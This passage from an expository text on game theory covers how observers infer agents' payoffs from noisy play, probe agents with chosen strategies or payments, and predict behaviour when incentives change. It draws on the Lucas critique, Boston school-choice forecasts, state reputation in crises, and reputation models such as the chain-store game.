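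With softmax choice, how often the partner cheats is evidence of how much more it values honouring than cheating. If it has η = 1 and cheats on 27 per cent of deliveries, honouring must be worth 1 more to it than cheating, which makes f equal to 10. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) cites a 2022 proof by Jibang Wu and colleagues that noisy play is in this respect more informative than Nash equilibrium play.

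Junyi Liao and colleagues (2025) used this to recover payoffs in zero-sum games between two softmax players. For any two of an agent's actions, b and b′,

ln [P(b)/P(b′)] = η × (average payoff of b − average payoff of b′)

An agent with n actions provides n − 1 independent equations of this kind. If its payoffs depend on more than n − 1 unknown numbers, the observer cannot solve for them, however accurately it measures the frequencies. Even when the observer has enough equations, rare actions make the payoffs harder to estimate. The observer must watch thousands of rounds to measure, even roughly, the frequency of an action the agent takes once in a thousand, and Bergerault and colleagues note that the error bound of Liao and colleagues grows as actions become rarer.

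Other researchers keep the whole set of payoffs that fit the observed behaviour instead of choosing one. Till Freihaut and Giorgia Ramponi found that this set may not even show whether a game is cooperative or competitive. For example, suppose two players each choose left or right with equal probability. This is an equilibrium if both gain by matching, but also if one gains when they match and the other gains when they differ. Annalisa Barbara and colleagues (2026) worked out how many observations it takes to estimate the set so that every member of the true set is close to some member of the estimated set, and vice versa. An observer with such an estimate knows which payoffs remain possible, but still has to choose an action.

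*Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, 2026) presents methods for robots that share a road or corridor with other agents. One method assumes that everyone is playing an equilibrium and searches for the objectives that make the observed movements most probable. It estimates the agents' objectives, current states and future decisions together, which makes the inferences more accurate. Another method keeps several hypotheses about the other agents' intentions and estimates when the uncertainty will end, so that the robot can prepare a separate plan for each hypothesis from that moment on.

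### Two partners that look the same

Bergerault and colleagues study an observer that commits to a strategy, which the agent sees and responds to by the softmax rule. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. If the observer takes action a with probability μ(a), and r(a, b) is the agent's payoff when the observer plays a and the agent plays b, the agent's choices follow

P(b) = exp(η × sum over a of μ(a) r(a, b)) / [the same expression summed over all of the agent's actions]

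The agent's behaviour depends on the individual payoffs r(a, b) only through their average, weighted by how often the observer takes each action. Adding the same constant to the average payoffs of all the agent's actions doesn't change its behaviour. An observer that never varies its strategy can therefore learn only these averages, up to a constant.

Suppose the observer announces how often it will inspect deliveries, and the partner decides whether to honour the agreement or cheat before it knows whether the observer will inspect a particular delivery. A wary partner cheats when it expects not to be caught, while a proud partner works well when trusted but resents inspections.

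| | Wary partner honours | Wary partner cheats | Proud partner honours | Proud partner cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer inspects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Observer does not inspect | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

If the observer inspects half of all deliveries, honouring and cheating are both worth 3 on average to either partner. Both partners therefore honour half their deliveries, and even a million observations would not distinguish them. If the observer inspects every delivery, honouring is worth 2 more than cheating to the wary partner and 2 less to the proud one. At η = 1, the wary partner honours 88 per cent of deliveries and the proud one 12 per cent. If the observer inspects nothing, these figures are reversed.

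The observer should inspect everything with one partner and nothing with the other. If it does not know which partner it has, it cannot find a good compromise. Whatever inspection rate it chooses, the two partners' rates of honouring fall short of 88 per cent by a total of 76 percentage points, so at least one falls short by 38 points or more.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that, for any fixed strategy the observer uses, there are two sets of payoffs for the agent that produce identical behaviour but call for opposite responses. No method that relies only on play against that strategy can guarantee a shortfall below a certain size with a probability above 1/2, however much data it has. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and η = 1, that size is about 0.08. The proof concerns the worst case, and many agents would reveal enough against a fixed strategy, but the observer cannot tell from the data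 whether it is facing one of the bad cases.

The observer can resolve the example quickly by switching to inspecting everything. Each honoured delivery then multiplies the odds that the partner is wary by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4, so two in a row take the odds from even to 55 to 1. The observer also doesn't need to try every inspection rate. Once it has measured the difference between honouring and cheating with full inspection and with none, it can calculate the difference for any rate in between.

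### Choosing what to try next

In larger games, the observer needs a way to decide which strategies are worth trying. Bergerault and colleagues assume that the agent's payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the value of the goods and the chance of inspection, and that only the weights are unknown. Their algorithm first spreads some trials over the observer's actions to cover all the features. Then, after each response, it finds the weights that make all the responses so far most probable and chooses the next strategy whose response should add the most information.

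It measures this by Fisher information, which indicates how sharply the probability of the data changes with the weights. For an agent with two actions, one unknown weight, and a probability p of choosing the first action, the information from one response is

η² × p(1 − p) × (difference between the actions in the feature)²

In the inspection example, the feature can be the difference between the two actions' average payoffs for a wary partner. The weight is then 1 for the wary partner and −1 for the proud one. If the observer inspects half of all deliveries, the difference is 0, so a response carries no information. The information per response is 0.04 when the observer inspects 60 per cent of deliveries and 0.42 when it inspects all of them, so one delivery under full inspection gives about as much information as eleven at 60 per cent.

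After K responses in the main phase, the observer computes its best strategy for the estimated weights. Bergerault and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this strategy's shortfall from the best possible one is at most proportional to 1/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes about four times as many observations. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in every game. In the hard cases they construct, the shortfall is at least √(d/K)/44 of the observer's largest payoff, where d is the number of features. With 32 features and 3,200 observations, that is about 0.2 per cent.

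The guarantee requires a first phase whose length grows exponentially with η and with the size of the weights. An agent that almost always takes its best action seldom shows how much it values the others, so the observer needs many trials before its estimates are good enough to guide the search. If the product of η and the largest possible size of the weights rises from 2 to 5, the exponential part of the required length rises from 55 to about 22,000. The first phase may matter less in practice, since the algorithm can run without it and it made little difference in the main experiment.

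### The anti-poaching test

Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, which other researchers had built from records of elephant movements. Rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules, and poachers choose one of 23 places on a map of the park. The poachers' payoff depends on three features: how many animals a place has, how much of the patrol covers it, and the product of the two. Bergerault and colleagues compared six ways of learning the weights of these features.

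| Method | What it observes |
|---|---|
| Active algorithm | Responses to patrols it chooses for their information |
| Changing random patrols | Responses to a new random patrol each time |
| One random patrol | Responses to a single patrol, chosen at random |
| Expert patrol | Responses to the patrol that is already best for the rangers |
| Equilibrium, poachers only | Poachers' choices when both sides play a noisy equilibrium |
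| Equilibrium, both sides | The same, plus the rangers' choices, in a game known to be zero-sum |

The last three methods require somebody to have already solved the game, an advantage real rangers would rarely have. Even so, the active algorithm roughly matched or beat all the others over 50 runs. Its lead over the expert-patrol method was small for the original patrol objective, but clearer when Bergerault and colleagues used the same estimates to plan patrols for ten other objectives, such as protecting particular areas. This makes sense, because responses to the best patrol are most useful for planning similar patrols, and a new objective may call for a patrol unlike any the poachers have faced.

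In a second, artificial game, only one of the observer's actions revealed anything about the agent's payoffs. The active algorithm found that action quickly, and its lead over the two random methods grew as Bergerault and colleagues added uninformative actions.

The simulated poachers chose by the softmax rule, with the same three features and value of η that the algorithm assumed, so the tests show that choosing informative patrols helps when the model is right. They don't measure how well it works on real poachers, who may care about something other than those features, respond slowly to a new patrol, or make systematic mistakes.

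### Paying the agent to reveal its payoffs

This kind of probing is especially difficult when the agent responds slowly. An agent that learns by trial and error may keep responding to the old inspection rate after the observer has changed it. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result that an observer who can influence such an agent only through their own play may be unable to learn the agent's payoffs without knowing how the agent learns. They show that an observer who can also pay the agent does not need to know this, assuming only that the agent keeps its regret low over many rounds.

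Raising the payment for one action until a learning agent switches to it reveals little about what the agent wants, because its past payments also affect what it does now. If it has done much better so far than any single action would have, it can act almost arbitrarily for many rounds and still have low regret.

Zhang and colleagues' method instead treats the payments as the observer's moves in a zero-sum game. The agent tries to maximise its payoff plus payment, and the observer tries to minimise it while keeping the sum of the payments on offer fixed. The observer succeeds when payoff plus payment is the same for every action, which means that differences between the payments exactly offset differences between the agent's own payoffs.

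Suppose cheating is worth 5 to a partner and honouring is worth 3, and the observer starts by offering a payment of 5 for either. After each round, it lowers the payment for the action the partner chose by 0.25 and raises the other by 0.25. If the partner cheats four times, the payment for honouring rises to 6 and the payment for cheating falls to 4. Each action now gives the partner a total of 9, and the payments will hover around these values. The observer can infer from their averages that cheating is worth 2 more than honouring. It can't learn the payoffs themselves, because a partner with payoffs of 12 and 10 would respond in the same way.

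The method works for any agent with low regret. The observer needs about four times as many rounds to halve the error, as it does with Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm.

With several agents, the observer also has to control what the others do while it studies one. It tells each which action to take and pays them enough to obey, then repeats this for every combination of their actions. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations. Zhang and colleagues prove that any method needs a number of rounds that grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of combinations, so fully learning a game with many players is impractical.

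### What probing costs

Paying an agent is expensive when the observer doesn't know how much the agent's payoffs might differ. In the example, the observer pays about 5 a round to learn about a partner whose honoured deals are worth only 2 to the observer. Zhang and colleagues show that this expense can't always be avoided, because in some games the total payment must grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

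The expense matters less if the relationship is long. Zhang and colleagues also describe an observer that first learns the payoffs, then uses payments and private recommendations to steer the agents towards the outcome it wants. Its average result, after subtracting all payments, approaches the best it could guarantee if it had known the game from the start. The guaranteed limit on the gap shrinks slowly, in proportion to one over the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

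Bergerault and colleagues' guarantee covers only the observer's final strategy. It doesn't cover what the observer loses while trying out strategies that are informative but may be bad. In the inspection example, suppose inspections are free and the observer has the same payoffs as in the dealing game, 2 and −4. If the partner is equally likely to be wary or proud, the observer loses 1 on average on the first delivery at any inspection rate, so it would stay out if it planned only one deal.

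If the observer is certain to inspect the first delivery, the partner's response shows with 88 per cent probability which kind of partner it is. The observer then inspects every later delivery if the partner honoured the first and none if it cheated, and the chance that the next delivery is honoured rises to 79 per cent. Each later delivery is then worth about 0.74 to the observer, so inspecting the first is worthwhile if at least two more follow. Inspecting half the deliveries instead would lose 1 each time and teach the observer nothing.

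These figures assume that the partner's first response is typical. A partner that knows the observer will base later terms on that response may give a misleading one. A probe can also provoke a lasting reaction, for example if the agent punishes a particular first move forever. And a probe is not worth making if no result would change the observer's decision. If the observer lost 40 instead of 4 on a cheated delivery, it would lose about 3 per delivery even with the right inspection policy for a partner it had identified with certainty, so it would stay out whatever the probe showed.

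## Do past actions still predict when incentives change?

Trying new terms on an agent can be expensive, so observers often rely on what it has already done. Suppose a partner with a discount factor of 0.6 has honoured five ordinary deals. Honouring earns it 3 per round, while cheating earns it 5 once and 1 in each later round. Honouring is therefore worth 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5 and cheating 5 + 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 6.5, so it would honour a sixth ordinary deal too. But the sixth deal is unusually large, and cheating on it earns 11, which raises the total value of cheating to 12.5. The partner would need a discount factor of at least (11 − 3)/(11 − 1) = 0.8 to honour this deal, so it cheats despite its record.

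An observer that uses fictitious play predicts that the partner will honour the large deal, because it has honoured all five past deals. An observer that weighs the reliable type against the opportunist puts the chance at 0.88. Neither forecast accounts for the size of the deal. If the observers' payoffs are still 2 for an honoured deal and −4 for a broken one, both make the deal and lose 4.

Seeing more ordinary deals would not have helped the observer predict whether the partner would honour a large one. Suppose the observer thinks the partner's discount factor is equally likely to be 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9, and that no partner expects a large deal. The first kept deal rules out 0.4, because a partner with that factor would have cheated at once. The chance that the partner would honour a large deal rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then stays there, because partners with factors of 0.6 and 0.9 both honour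 every ordinary deal.

An observer would learn more from one deal on which cheating pays 8 than from 500 ordinary ones, since a partner honours it only if the partner's discount factor is at least 5/7, or about 0.71. However, this test fails if the partner knows that the large deal comes next. A partner with a factor of 0.6 would then honour the first deal, because cheating on it would yield 9.5, while honouring it and cheating on the large one would yield 3 + 0.6 × 12.5 = 10.5.

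### Lucas's argument

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), put this problem in a general form. He was criticising the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. Such a model predicts the next state of the economy from its present state, the policy and chance events:

next state = F(present state, policy, θ, chance)

Here θ stands for quantities that economists estimate from past data, such as how much people spend out of an extra pound of income. To compare two policies, an economist puts each into the formula and leaves F and θ unchanged. Lucas objected that θ describes the decisions of people choosing what was best for them under the old policy. A new policy changes which decisions are best, so θ changes too. In the dealing game, θ would be the share of deals the partner honours, and making the deal larger changes that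 share from 1 to 0.

In one of Lucas's examples, people spend 90 per cent of their expected long-run income, which they estimate from past years, giving each year 0.7 times the weight of the year after it. An economist who watches them for long enough will find a formula that predicts their spending well. The government then announces a permanent payment of 100 a year. People who understand the announcement immediately spend 90 more a year. With a discount factor of 0.95, the old formula predicts 30 more in the first year, 48 in the second and 61 in the third. The error shrinks every year, but Lucas showed that it can last forever if the payment grows at a steady rate.

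Expectations can make an even larger difference to investment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of tax credits for new equipment as if firms believed that every credit was permanent. But governments often want a temporary credit, so that firms will buy equipment during a slump instead of waiting. Lucas considered a credit available for one year at a time, with gaps that average five years. In his model, introducing this credit increases the amount of equipment firms want, and the increase is about 4.5 times what Hall and Jorgenson's assumption implies. He expected this figure to be somewhat lower if the model treated delays more realistically.

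Lucas's third example was the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists had concluded that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting permanent inflation. In his model, sellers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they partly mistake a general rise for higher demand for their own goods. Suppose they expect inflation of 2 per cent, and each percentage point above this raises output by half a per cent. In past years with 4 per cent inflation, output was 1 per cent above trend. If the government now keeps inflation at 4 per cent, sellers come to expect it and output returns to trend.

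Lucas praised the short-term forecasts of these models and expected them to improve. Forecasters kept them accurate partly by ignoring most data from before 1947, re-estimating their equations often, and correcting them for recent errors. An observer can similarly give a partner's older deals less weight. This works if θ changes slowly, but some policies make it jump. For example, if the government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income, because their long-run income has hardly changed.

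To predict how people will respond to a new policy, an economist also needs to know what they believe about it. Lucas thought economists could predict the response if the government adopted a rule that everyone discussed and understood. If it made a series of decisions with no announced pattern, people would work out the policy only gradually, in a way economists couldn't predict. An observer in the dealing game that punishes some cheats and forgives others without explanation has the same difficulty predicting the response.

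### Forecasts made before the rules changed

We can't tell from Lucas's argument how large the errors will be in a particular case. To find out, economists can publish a forecast before a policy changes and compare it with what happens. Pathak and Shi published such a forecast before Boston reformed its school choice system, in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014), and compared it with the results in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (2018).

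Families in Boston rank schools from a menu, and a computer assigns the places. Under the city's assignment rules, a family cannot gain by misreporting its preferences, so Pathak and Shi took the rankings as evidence of what families want. Until 2013, the menus depended mainly on which of three large zones a family lived in. A reform then gave each address its own menu. For an average applicant to the younger of the two entry grades, it removed 16 schools, added 3 and kept 9.

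Pathak and Shi's main models estimate how much families value things like a short walk, good test scores or a brother or sister at the same school. The models assume that families then choose by the softmax rule. Suppose that families on one street have put school A first half the time, B 30 per cent of the time and C 20 per cent. If A is no longer offered, the simplest such model divides its share between B and C in proportion to their own shares, which gives B 60 per cent and C 40. If a new school opens, the model can estimate its share from features such as distance and test scores, whereas an observer that only counted past choices would have no basis for an estimate. This matters because about a tenth of the top-five choices under the new plan were options the family could not have chosen before.

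For comparison, Pathak and Shi used a rule of thumb that requires no estimation. It assumes that children already at a school rank it first, and that others start with any school a sibling attends. After that, families prefer schools in a higher official quality tier and, within a tier, closer schools. The rule has extra steps for children learning English.

The first test of both approaches used data from 2012 to forecast 2013, when the menus stayed the same. In the younger grade, the rule of thumb was wrong about which of two options a family preferred 30 per cent of the time and the estimated models 18 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models were less successful with totals for each neighbourhood, such as how far children would travel and how many would get no place. Even without a change in the rules, their 95 per cent prediction intervals were too narrow, containing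 the true result only about 70 per cent of the time.

After the reform, the rule of thumb did as well as the estimated models in one of the two grades. But most of the models' trouble came from a separate forecast of who would apply, which Pathak and Shi based on the numbers from the previous four years. When they used the actual applicants instead, the estimated models consistently did better than the rule of thumb. Re-estimating the models from choices made after the reform did not improve them significantly. This suggests that families' preferences had changed little, and that the models captured those preferences well enough to predict choices from the new menus.

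The Boston test supports using past actions to estimate what agents want, and then predicting what they will do under new conditions. But it was a favourable case, because families could choose well without predicting what other families would do. Airlines have to consider their rivals when they set prices. Craig Peters (2006), whom Pathak and Shi cite in a footnote, found that simulations of airline mergers did not accurately predict ticket prices afterwards.

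Other forecasts have done better. Before San Francisco opened its BART rail system in the 1970s, Daniel McFadden and colleagues surveyed how people travelled and used a softmax model to predict who would take the train. McFadden later argued that the forecast's success showed models of individual choice could outperform the conventional methods. Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair (2011) designed a new pay scheme using a model of how people respond to pay, and reported that the results matched their predictions.

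### Do states judge threats by the past?

International relations scholars have argued for decades about whether a state that backs down in one crisis makes another more likely. American leaders have often believed that it does, and this belief helped bring the United States into the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), argues that they were mistaken, and that leaders believe a threat if the other side has the power to carry it out and an important interest in doing so, whatever it did in earlier crises.

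Press's evidence comes from records of how leaders reasoned during crises, including those before the Second World War, over Berlin and over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Britain and France repeatedly gave way to Germany in the 1930s. If German leaders had judged them by this record, they would have found each new threat less believable. He found that German leaders believed the threats while the military balance favoured Britain and France, and dismissed them once it favoured Germany.

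Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, studied a much larger set of cases, using a database of 2,332 military threats, displays of force and clashes between states from 1816 to 2001. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one had started a dispute with the other, and whether the target had recently yielded in a dispute without using force. They gave a country a score of 1 in the year after it yielded, then reduced the score by 0.1 each year until it reached 0.

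They counted only disputes that another country started, because a government that has just backed down may pick a fight to restore its image. They also adjusted for military strength, distance, alliances, democracy and the number of disputes the target had been in during the previous ten years. The last adjustment is needed because a country that gets into many disputes would yield more often and face more challenges even if nobody paid attention to its record. The table shows the main results.

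| Countries compared | Chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the country it yielded to | About 60 per cent higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, compared with not in ten years (territorial challenges only) | More than 15 times as high |
| No military victory in ten years, compared with one last year | 50 per cent higher |

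Most pairs of countries have no dispute in most years, so even a doubled chance of one is usually small. Several other factors, such as military strength, had larger effects than recent yielding. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that past actions don't matter. Challenges were also about as strongly related to a retreat by a former leader as to one by a leader still in power.

Press asked what leaders talked about once a crisis had begun, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo asked which countries faced a crisis in the first place. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out that a country's past actions may be why others think it has little interest in fighting. Officials who have reached this conclusion may then discuss the country's interests without mentioning the past actions that led them to it.

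Suppose a rival thinks a state is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute, and the state then yields in a dispute. If irresolute states are three times as likely to yield, the chance that the state is resolute falls to 25 per cent, and the rival decides to challenge it. The state responds by mobilising its army, which resolute states are ten times as likely to do, so the chance rises to 77 per cent. The rival's officials would naturally spend the crisis discussing the mobilisation, although they might not have started the crisis without the earlier retreat.

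Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo use Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands as their historical example. Before the invasion, the Argentine foreign minister reasoned from the Suez crisis of 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate over the islands rather than fight. A researcher who read only the records from after the invasion would find no direct evidence that this history had mattered. Britain did fight, so the example also shows that relying on the past can mislead an observer.

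The statistics do not prove that challengers were responding to the earlier retreat. A country may yield because of a problem such as unrest at home, and then attract challengers because the problem continues. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found a similar relationship when they compared each pair of countries with itself over time, but this accounts only for permanent differences between pairs, not for temporary problems such as unrest. An observer can use the relationship to forecast challenges without knowing what causes it. But a leader deciding whether to back down needs to know whether doing so would cause more challenges, and the evidence for that is weaker.

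The results also suggest that a record predicts best when the new situation resembles the old one. A retreat over territory was followed by many more territorial challenges, but the link between other retreats and territorial challenges was much weaker and could have been due to chance. This fits the dealing game, where ordinary deals were good evidence only about other ordinary deals. Even the sceptical *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, accepts that the American record probably influences potential adversaries, but it rejects the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another.

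How much a broken commitment reveals about a state's reliability also depends on the incentives at the time. *How International Reputation Matters* (LeVeck and Narang, 2017) proposes a theory of alliances in which past violations are useful signals of reliability only under certain conditions. Suppose an alliance would have drawn a state into a war it was sure to lose, and 90 per cent of reliable states and 95 per cent of unreliable ones would have stayed out. Seeing the state stay out barely changes the odds that it is reliable. Now suppose the war was easier, and only 10 per cent of reliable states but 60 per cent of unreliable ones would have abandoned their ally. Seeing the state abandon its ally then multiplies the odds that it is unreliable by 6.

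### Which changes can each method handle?

A simple count of past actions can still predict an agent's behaviour when the agent changes gradually, provided the observer gives recent actions more weight. It is unreliable when the agent faces a new temptation or new options. Estimating the agent's goals from its past actions works better in these cases, if the goals stay the same and the observer has seen the agent in enough different situations to estimate them. Neither method helps much if the observer will face different agents, as happened with the applicants in Boston.

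An observer may also want to reuse an estimate of how people reason when incentives change. Suppose the target in the guessing game changes from two-thirds of the average to half. The cognitive hierarchy model, still with 1.5 steps of reasoning, now predicts an average guess of about 26.7 instead of 33.5, so the best guess is about 13. An observer that assumed the average would stay at 33.5 would guess 17, and one that expected equilibrium would guess 0. The model's prediction is reliable only if people think about as far ahead in the new game as they did in the old one.

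Predictions from incentives go wrong when the agent does not weigh its incentives. A partner that honours deals out of habit will also honour the large deal, on which cheating yields 11. After five kept deals, the observer cannot tell whether it has this partner or the calculating one with a discount factor of 0.6, because both would have kept all five. The observer should make the large deal only if it thinks the chance of a habitual partner is above 2/3. An observer that assumed every partner was calculating would refuse the deal and miss a gain of 2 whenever the partner was habitual.

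The agent may also fail to notice that its incentives have changed. Suppose the learning partner, which has 2 to gain by cheating and 6 to lose if the observer cuts it off, has seen 10 cheats, all of which were cut off. The observer then starts to forgive cheating without announcing it. After the partner has seen n cheats forgiven, it puts the chance of being cut off at 10/(10 + n). It will cheat once this falls below 1/3, which takes 21 forgiven cheats. Until then, the partner's record predicts its behaviour correctly, while an observer that considers only the new incentives expects it to cheat at once. If the observer announces the new policy and the partner believes it, the partner cheats on the next deal.

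## What happens when the agent knows it is observed?

An observer can learn from a partner's record because different types of partner produce different records. In the earlier example, reliable partners honoured 90 per cent of deals and opportunists 50 per cent, so five kept deals raised the probability that the partner was reliable from 0.50 to 0.95. But an opportunist that knows how the observer reasons can also honour 90 per cent of its deals for as long as it wants to be trusted. Both types then have a 0.59 probability of keeping five deals out of five, and the observer's probability stays at 0.50 however many deals the partner keeps.

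Suppose the observer thinks only half of opportunists imitate reliable partners. Five kept deals then raise the probability that the partner is reliable to 0.66, and no run of kept deals can raise it above 2/3, because a reliable partner is never more than twice as likely as an opportunist to produce such a run. The observer can still forecast the next ordinary deal well, since an imitator honours it as often as a reliable partner would, but it is harder to predict when the imitation will stop.

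### The chain-store game

Economists first worked this out for a shop that wants to frighten off competitors. In Reinhard Selten's chain-store game (1978), a chain has a branch in each of several towns and faces one possible rival in each, one after another. The rival decides whether to enter the market. If it does, the chain either gives way and shares the market or fights by cutting prices. Later rivals see everything that has happened. These payoffs fit the game:

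| | Rival gets | Chain gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Rival enters, chain gives way | 1/2 | 0 |
| Rival enters, chain fights | −1/2 | −1 |

As in the dealing game with a known last deal, we reason backwards from the end. The chain has nobody left to frighten in the last town, so it gives way there, and therefore in every earlier town too. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that this is strange, because even if the chain had fought every rival so far, the next one would still expect it to give way. The next rival would expect this because it is certain of the chain's payoffs and so learns nothing from the chain's past actions.

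Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, made rivals slightly unsure of the chain's preferences. Suppose rivals think there is a 10 per cent chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to giving way. A weak chain then has a reason to fight, because giving way would show every later rival that it is weak.

We can find out how long this works by reasoning backwards from the last town. The last rival stays out only if it thinks the chain is strong with probability above 1/2. In the second-last town, a weak chain fights just often enough that a fight raises this probability to 1/2. If the probability before the fight is p, the overall chance of a fight must be 2p, since Bayes' rule then gives p/(2p) = 1/2. The second-last rival loses by entering if the chance of a fight is above 1/2, so it stays out if p is above 1/4. Each further step back halves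 the threshold, so a rival with n towns left, including its own, stays out if p is above (1/2)ⁿ.

A 0.10 probability that the chain is strong is between 1/16 and 1/8, so every rival except the last three stays out. That means 17 stay out if there are 20 rivals, and 997 if there are 1,000. If the probability were only 1 in 1,000, all but the last nine would stay out.

The table shows what a fight would reveal at each stage. The rival with four towns left does not enter, so its row describes what would happen if it entered by mistake.

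| Towns left | Probability of a strong chain | Chance that a weak chain fights | Probability of a strong chain after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.10 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 78% | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 33% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 33% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0% | 1 |

Rivals learn nothing from an early fight, because weak and strong chains would both fight. They do learn from a late fight, because by then imitating a strong chain is starting to cost a weak one more than it gains. For most of the game, rivals stay out even though they are 90 per cent sure that the chain is weak.

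Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result by assuming that rivals see a small chance that the chain follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. As this chance approaches zero, the threat still deters rivals, but fights become very rare. Real examples are therefore hard to interpret. Government studies in the early twentieth century found that shipping companies had used "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors, but Milgrom and Roberts concede that it is hard to tell whether the companies meant to deter others.

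The same reasoning shows that observers can be willing to deal even when everyone knows which deal is the last. Suppose a partner will meet 20 observers in turn, each of whom deals at most once and sees the whole record. Only 10 per cent of partners are steady, meaning that they honour every deal. An observer needs a 2/3 chance of an honoured deal, so the thresholds are powers of 2/3 instead of 1/2. Since 0.10 lies between (2/3)⁶ and (2/3)⁵, the first 15 observers all deal. Opportunists honour all of the first 14 deals and may cheat in the 15th. If the observers had known that the partner was an opportunist, none of them would have dealt.

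These predictions depend on which unlikely types the observers consider possible. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, notes that a small chance of a chain that always gives way would change nothing. He also describes how Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that a suitable choice of unlikely type can support almost any average payoffs that give every player more than the one-shot equilibrium does.

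### How often a consistent agent can surprise an observer

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) derives a prediction that holds whatever other types the observer considers, as long as the observer gives some positive probability to a type committed to the action in question.

Suppose a seller chooses the quality of its goods every day, and buyers find out the quality whether or not they bought anything. They give a probability of 0.01 to a committed type that always supplies good quality. One day they expect good quality with probability π, and they see it. The committed type was certain to supply it, so by Bayes' rule

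P(committed after) = P(committed before) / π

After T days of good quality, this becomes

P(committed after T days) = 0.01 / (π₁ × π₂ × … × π_T)

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the product on the right can never fall below 0.01. Each day on which buyers expected good quality with a probability below 0.8 reduces the product by more than a fifth. Twenty such days can leave it just under 0.8²⁰, or 0.0115, but 21 would take it below 0.0092, which is impossible. Buyers who see only good quality can therefore expect it with a probability below 0.8 on at most 20 days. The general limit is

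number of such days ≤ ln(prior) / ln(0.8)

which is 20.6 here. Reducing the prior to 0.0001 only doubles the limit to 41.

The days on which buyers doubt the seller can come later. For example, buyers who suspect that the seller will cut quality on the hundredth day may expect high quality until then and low quality on that day.

The seller can also use the limit to work out what a good record is worth. Suppose buyers buy whenever they expect good quality with a probability of at least 0.8, and supplying it earns the seller 3 if they buy and 0 if they don't. A seller that always supplies good quality misses at most 20 sales. In the worst case these are the first 20, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its average payoff is at least 3 × 0.99²⁰, or 2.45. The seller gets at least this much in any equilibrium, because it could imitate the committed type. With a discount factor of 0.9, the guarantee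 is only 0.36. Greater patience therefore narrows the range of payoffs the seller can get, whereas under the folk theorem it allows more equilibria.

The result is about what buyers expect the seller to do, and they may never learn the seller's type. If every opportunist imitates the committed type perfectly and buyers know this, they are certain to expect good quality and learn nothing about the type when they get it, so the probability they assign to the committed type stays at 0.01. Wolitzky also discusses diners who want a cook who is both talented and hard-working. Months of hard work can convince them that the cook will keep working hard, but they may still doubt the cook's talent.

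The argument also fails if the observer cannot see what the agent would have done, as when the observer declines to deal with it. An agent that nobody deals with may never get the chance to build a reputation. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying when different strategies can look the same to the observer.

A long-lived observer can also suspect that the agent will change once it is trusted. Suppose an army stays away from a border while a neighbouring country's troops guard it. The neighbour can become sure that the army will stay away as long as the guards remain, but it has never seen what the army would do if they left. Wolitzky explains that the 1989 result can fail for this reason even if the agent is much more patient than the observer. The result can hold again if the agent might be a type that punishes the observer for withholding trust.

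### When a false reputation fades

Buyers often can't be sure from a product how careful its seller was, because careful sellers sometimes send out faulty products and careless ones sometimes send out good ones. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that when monitoring is imperfect in this way, an agent cannot forever keep a false reputation for behaviour it would have no reason to choose in a single round.

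Suppose 90 per cent of a careful seller's deliveries are good, compared with 50 per cent of a careless seller's. If buyers put the odds that a seller is careful at 1,000 to 1, one bad delivery lowers them only to 200 to 1. The seller can therefore save money by being careless once, with almost no damage to its reputation. If it is careless one time in ten, 86 per cent of its deliveries are good instead of 90, and buyers would need more than 200 deliveries to detect the difference confidently. But if the lapses continue, buyers eventually learn that the seller is not always careful.

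Cripps and colleagues stress that this result depends on imperfect observation. If buyers could see exactly what the seller did, a single lapse would reveal its type and they could stop buying, so the seller might have reason to behave well forever. The result also requires that every outcome be possible whatever the seller does, and that buyers be able to identify any fixed behaviour from enough outcomes.

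This is consistent with the guarantee for patient sellers because the two results concern different periods. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 300 days carry 95 per cent of the weight in the seller's average payoff. A reputation can last through most of that time and still disappear later. The theorem doesn't give a date by which this must happen.

Reputations in real markets often seem to last longer than this, and Wolitzky describes two explanations. One is that agents change, so if there is always a small chance that a new owner has taken over the business, buyers can never be certain that it is careless, and the seller has a reason to rebuild its reputation. The other is that observers forget. In a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2014), each observer sees only the recent past and trusts the agent more the longer it has gone without exploiting anyone. An agent that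 isn't committed to good behaviour exploits observers whenever its visible record is clean, then slowly rebuilds their trust and exploits them again.

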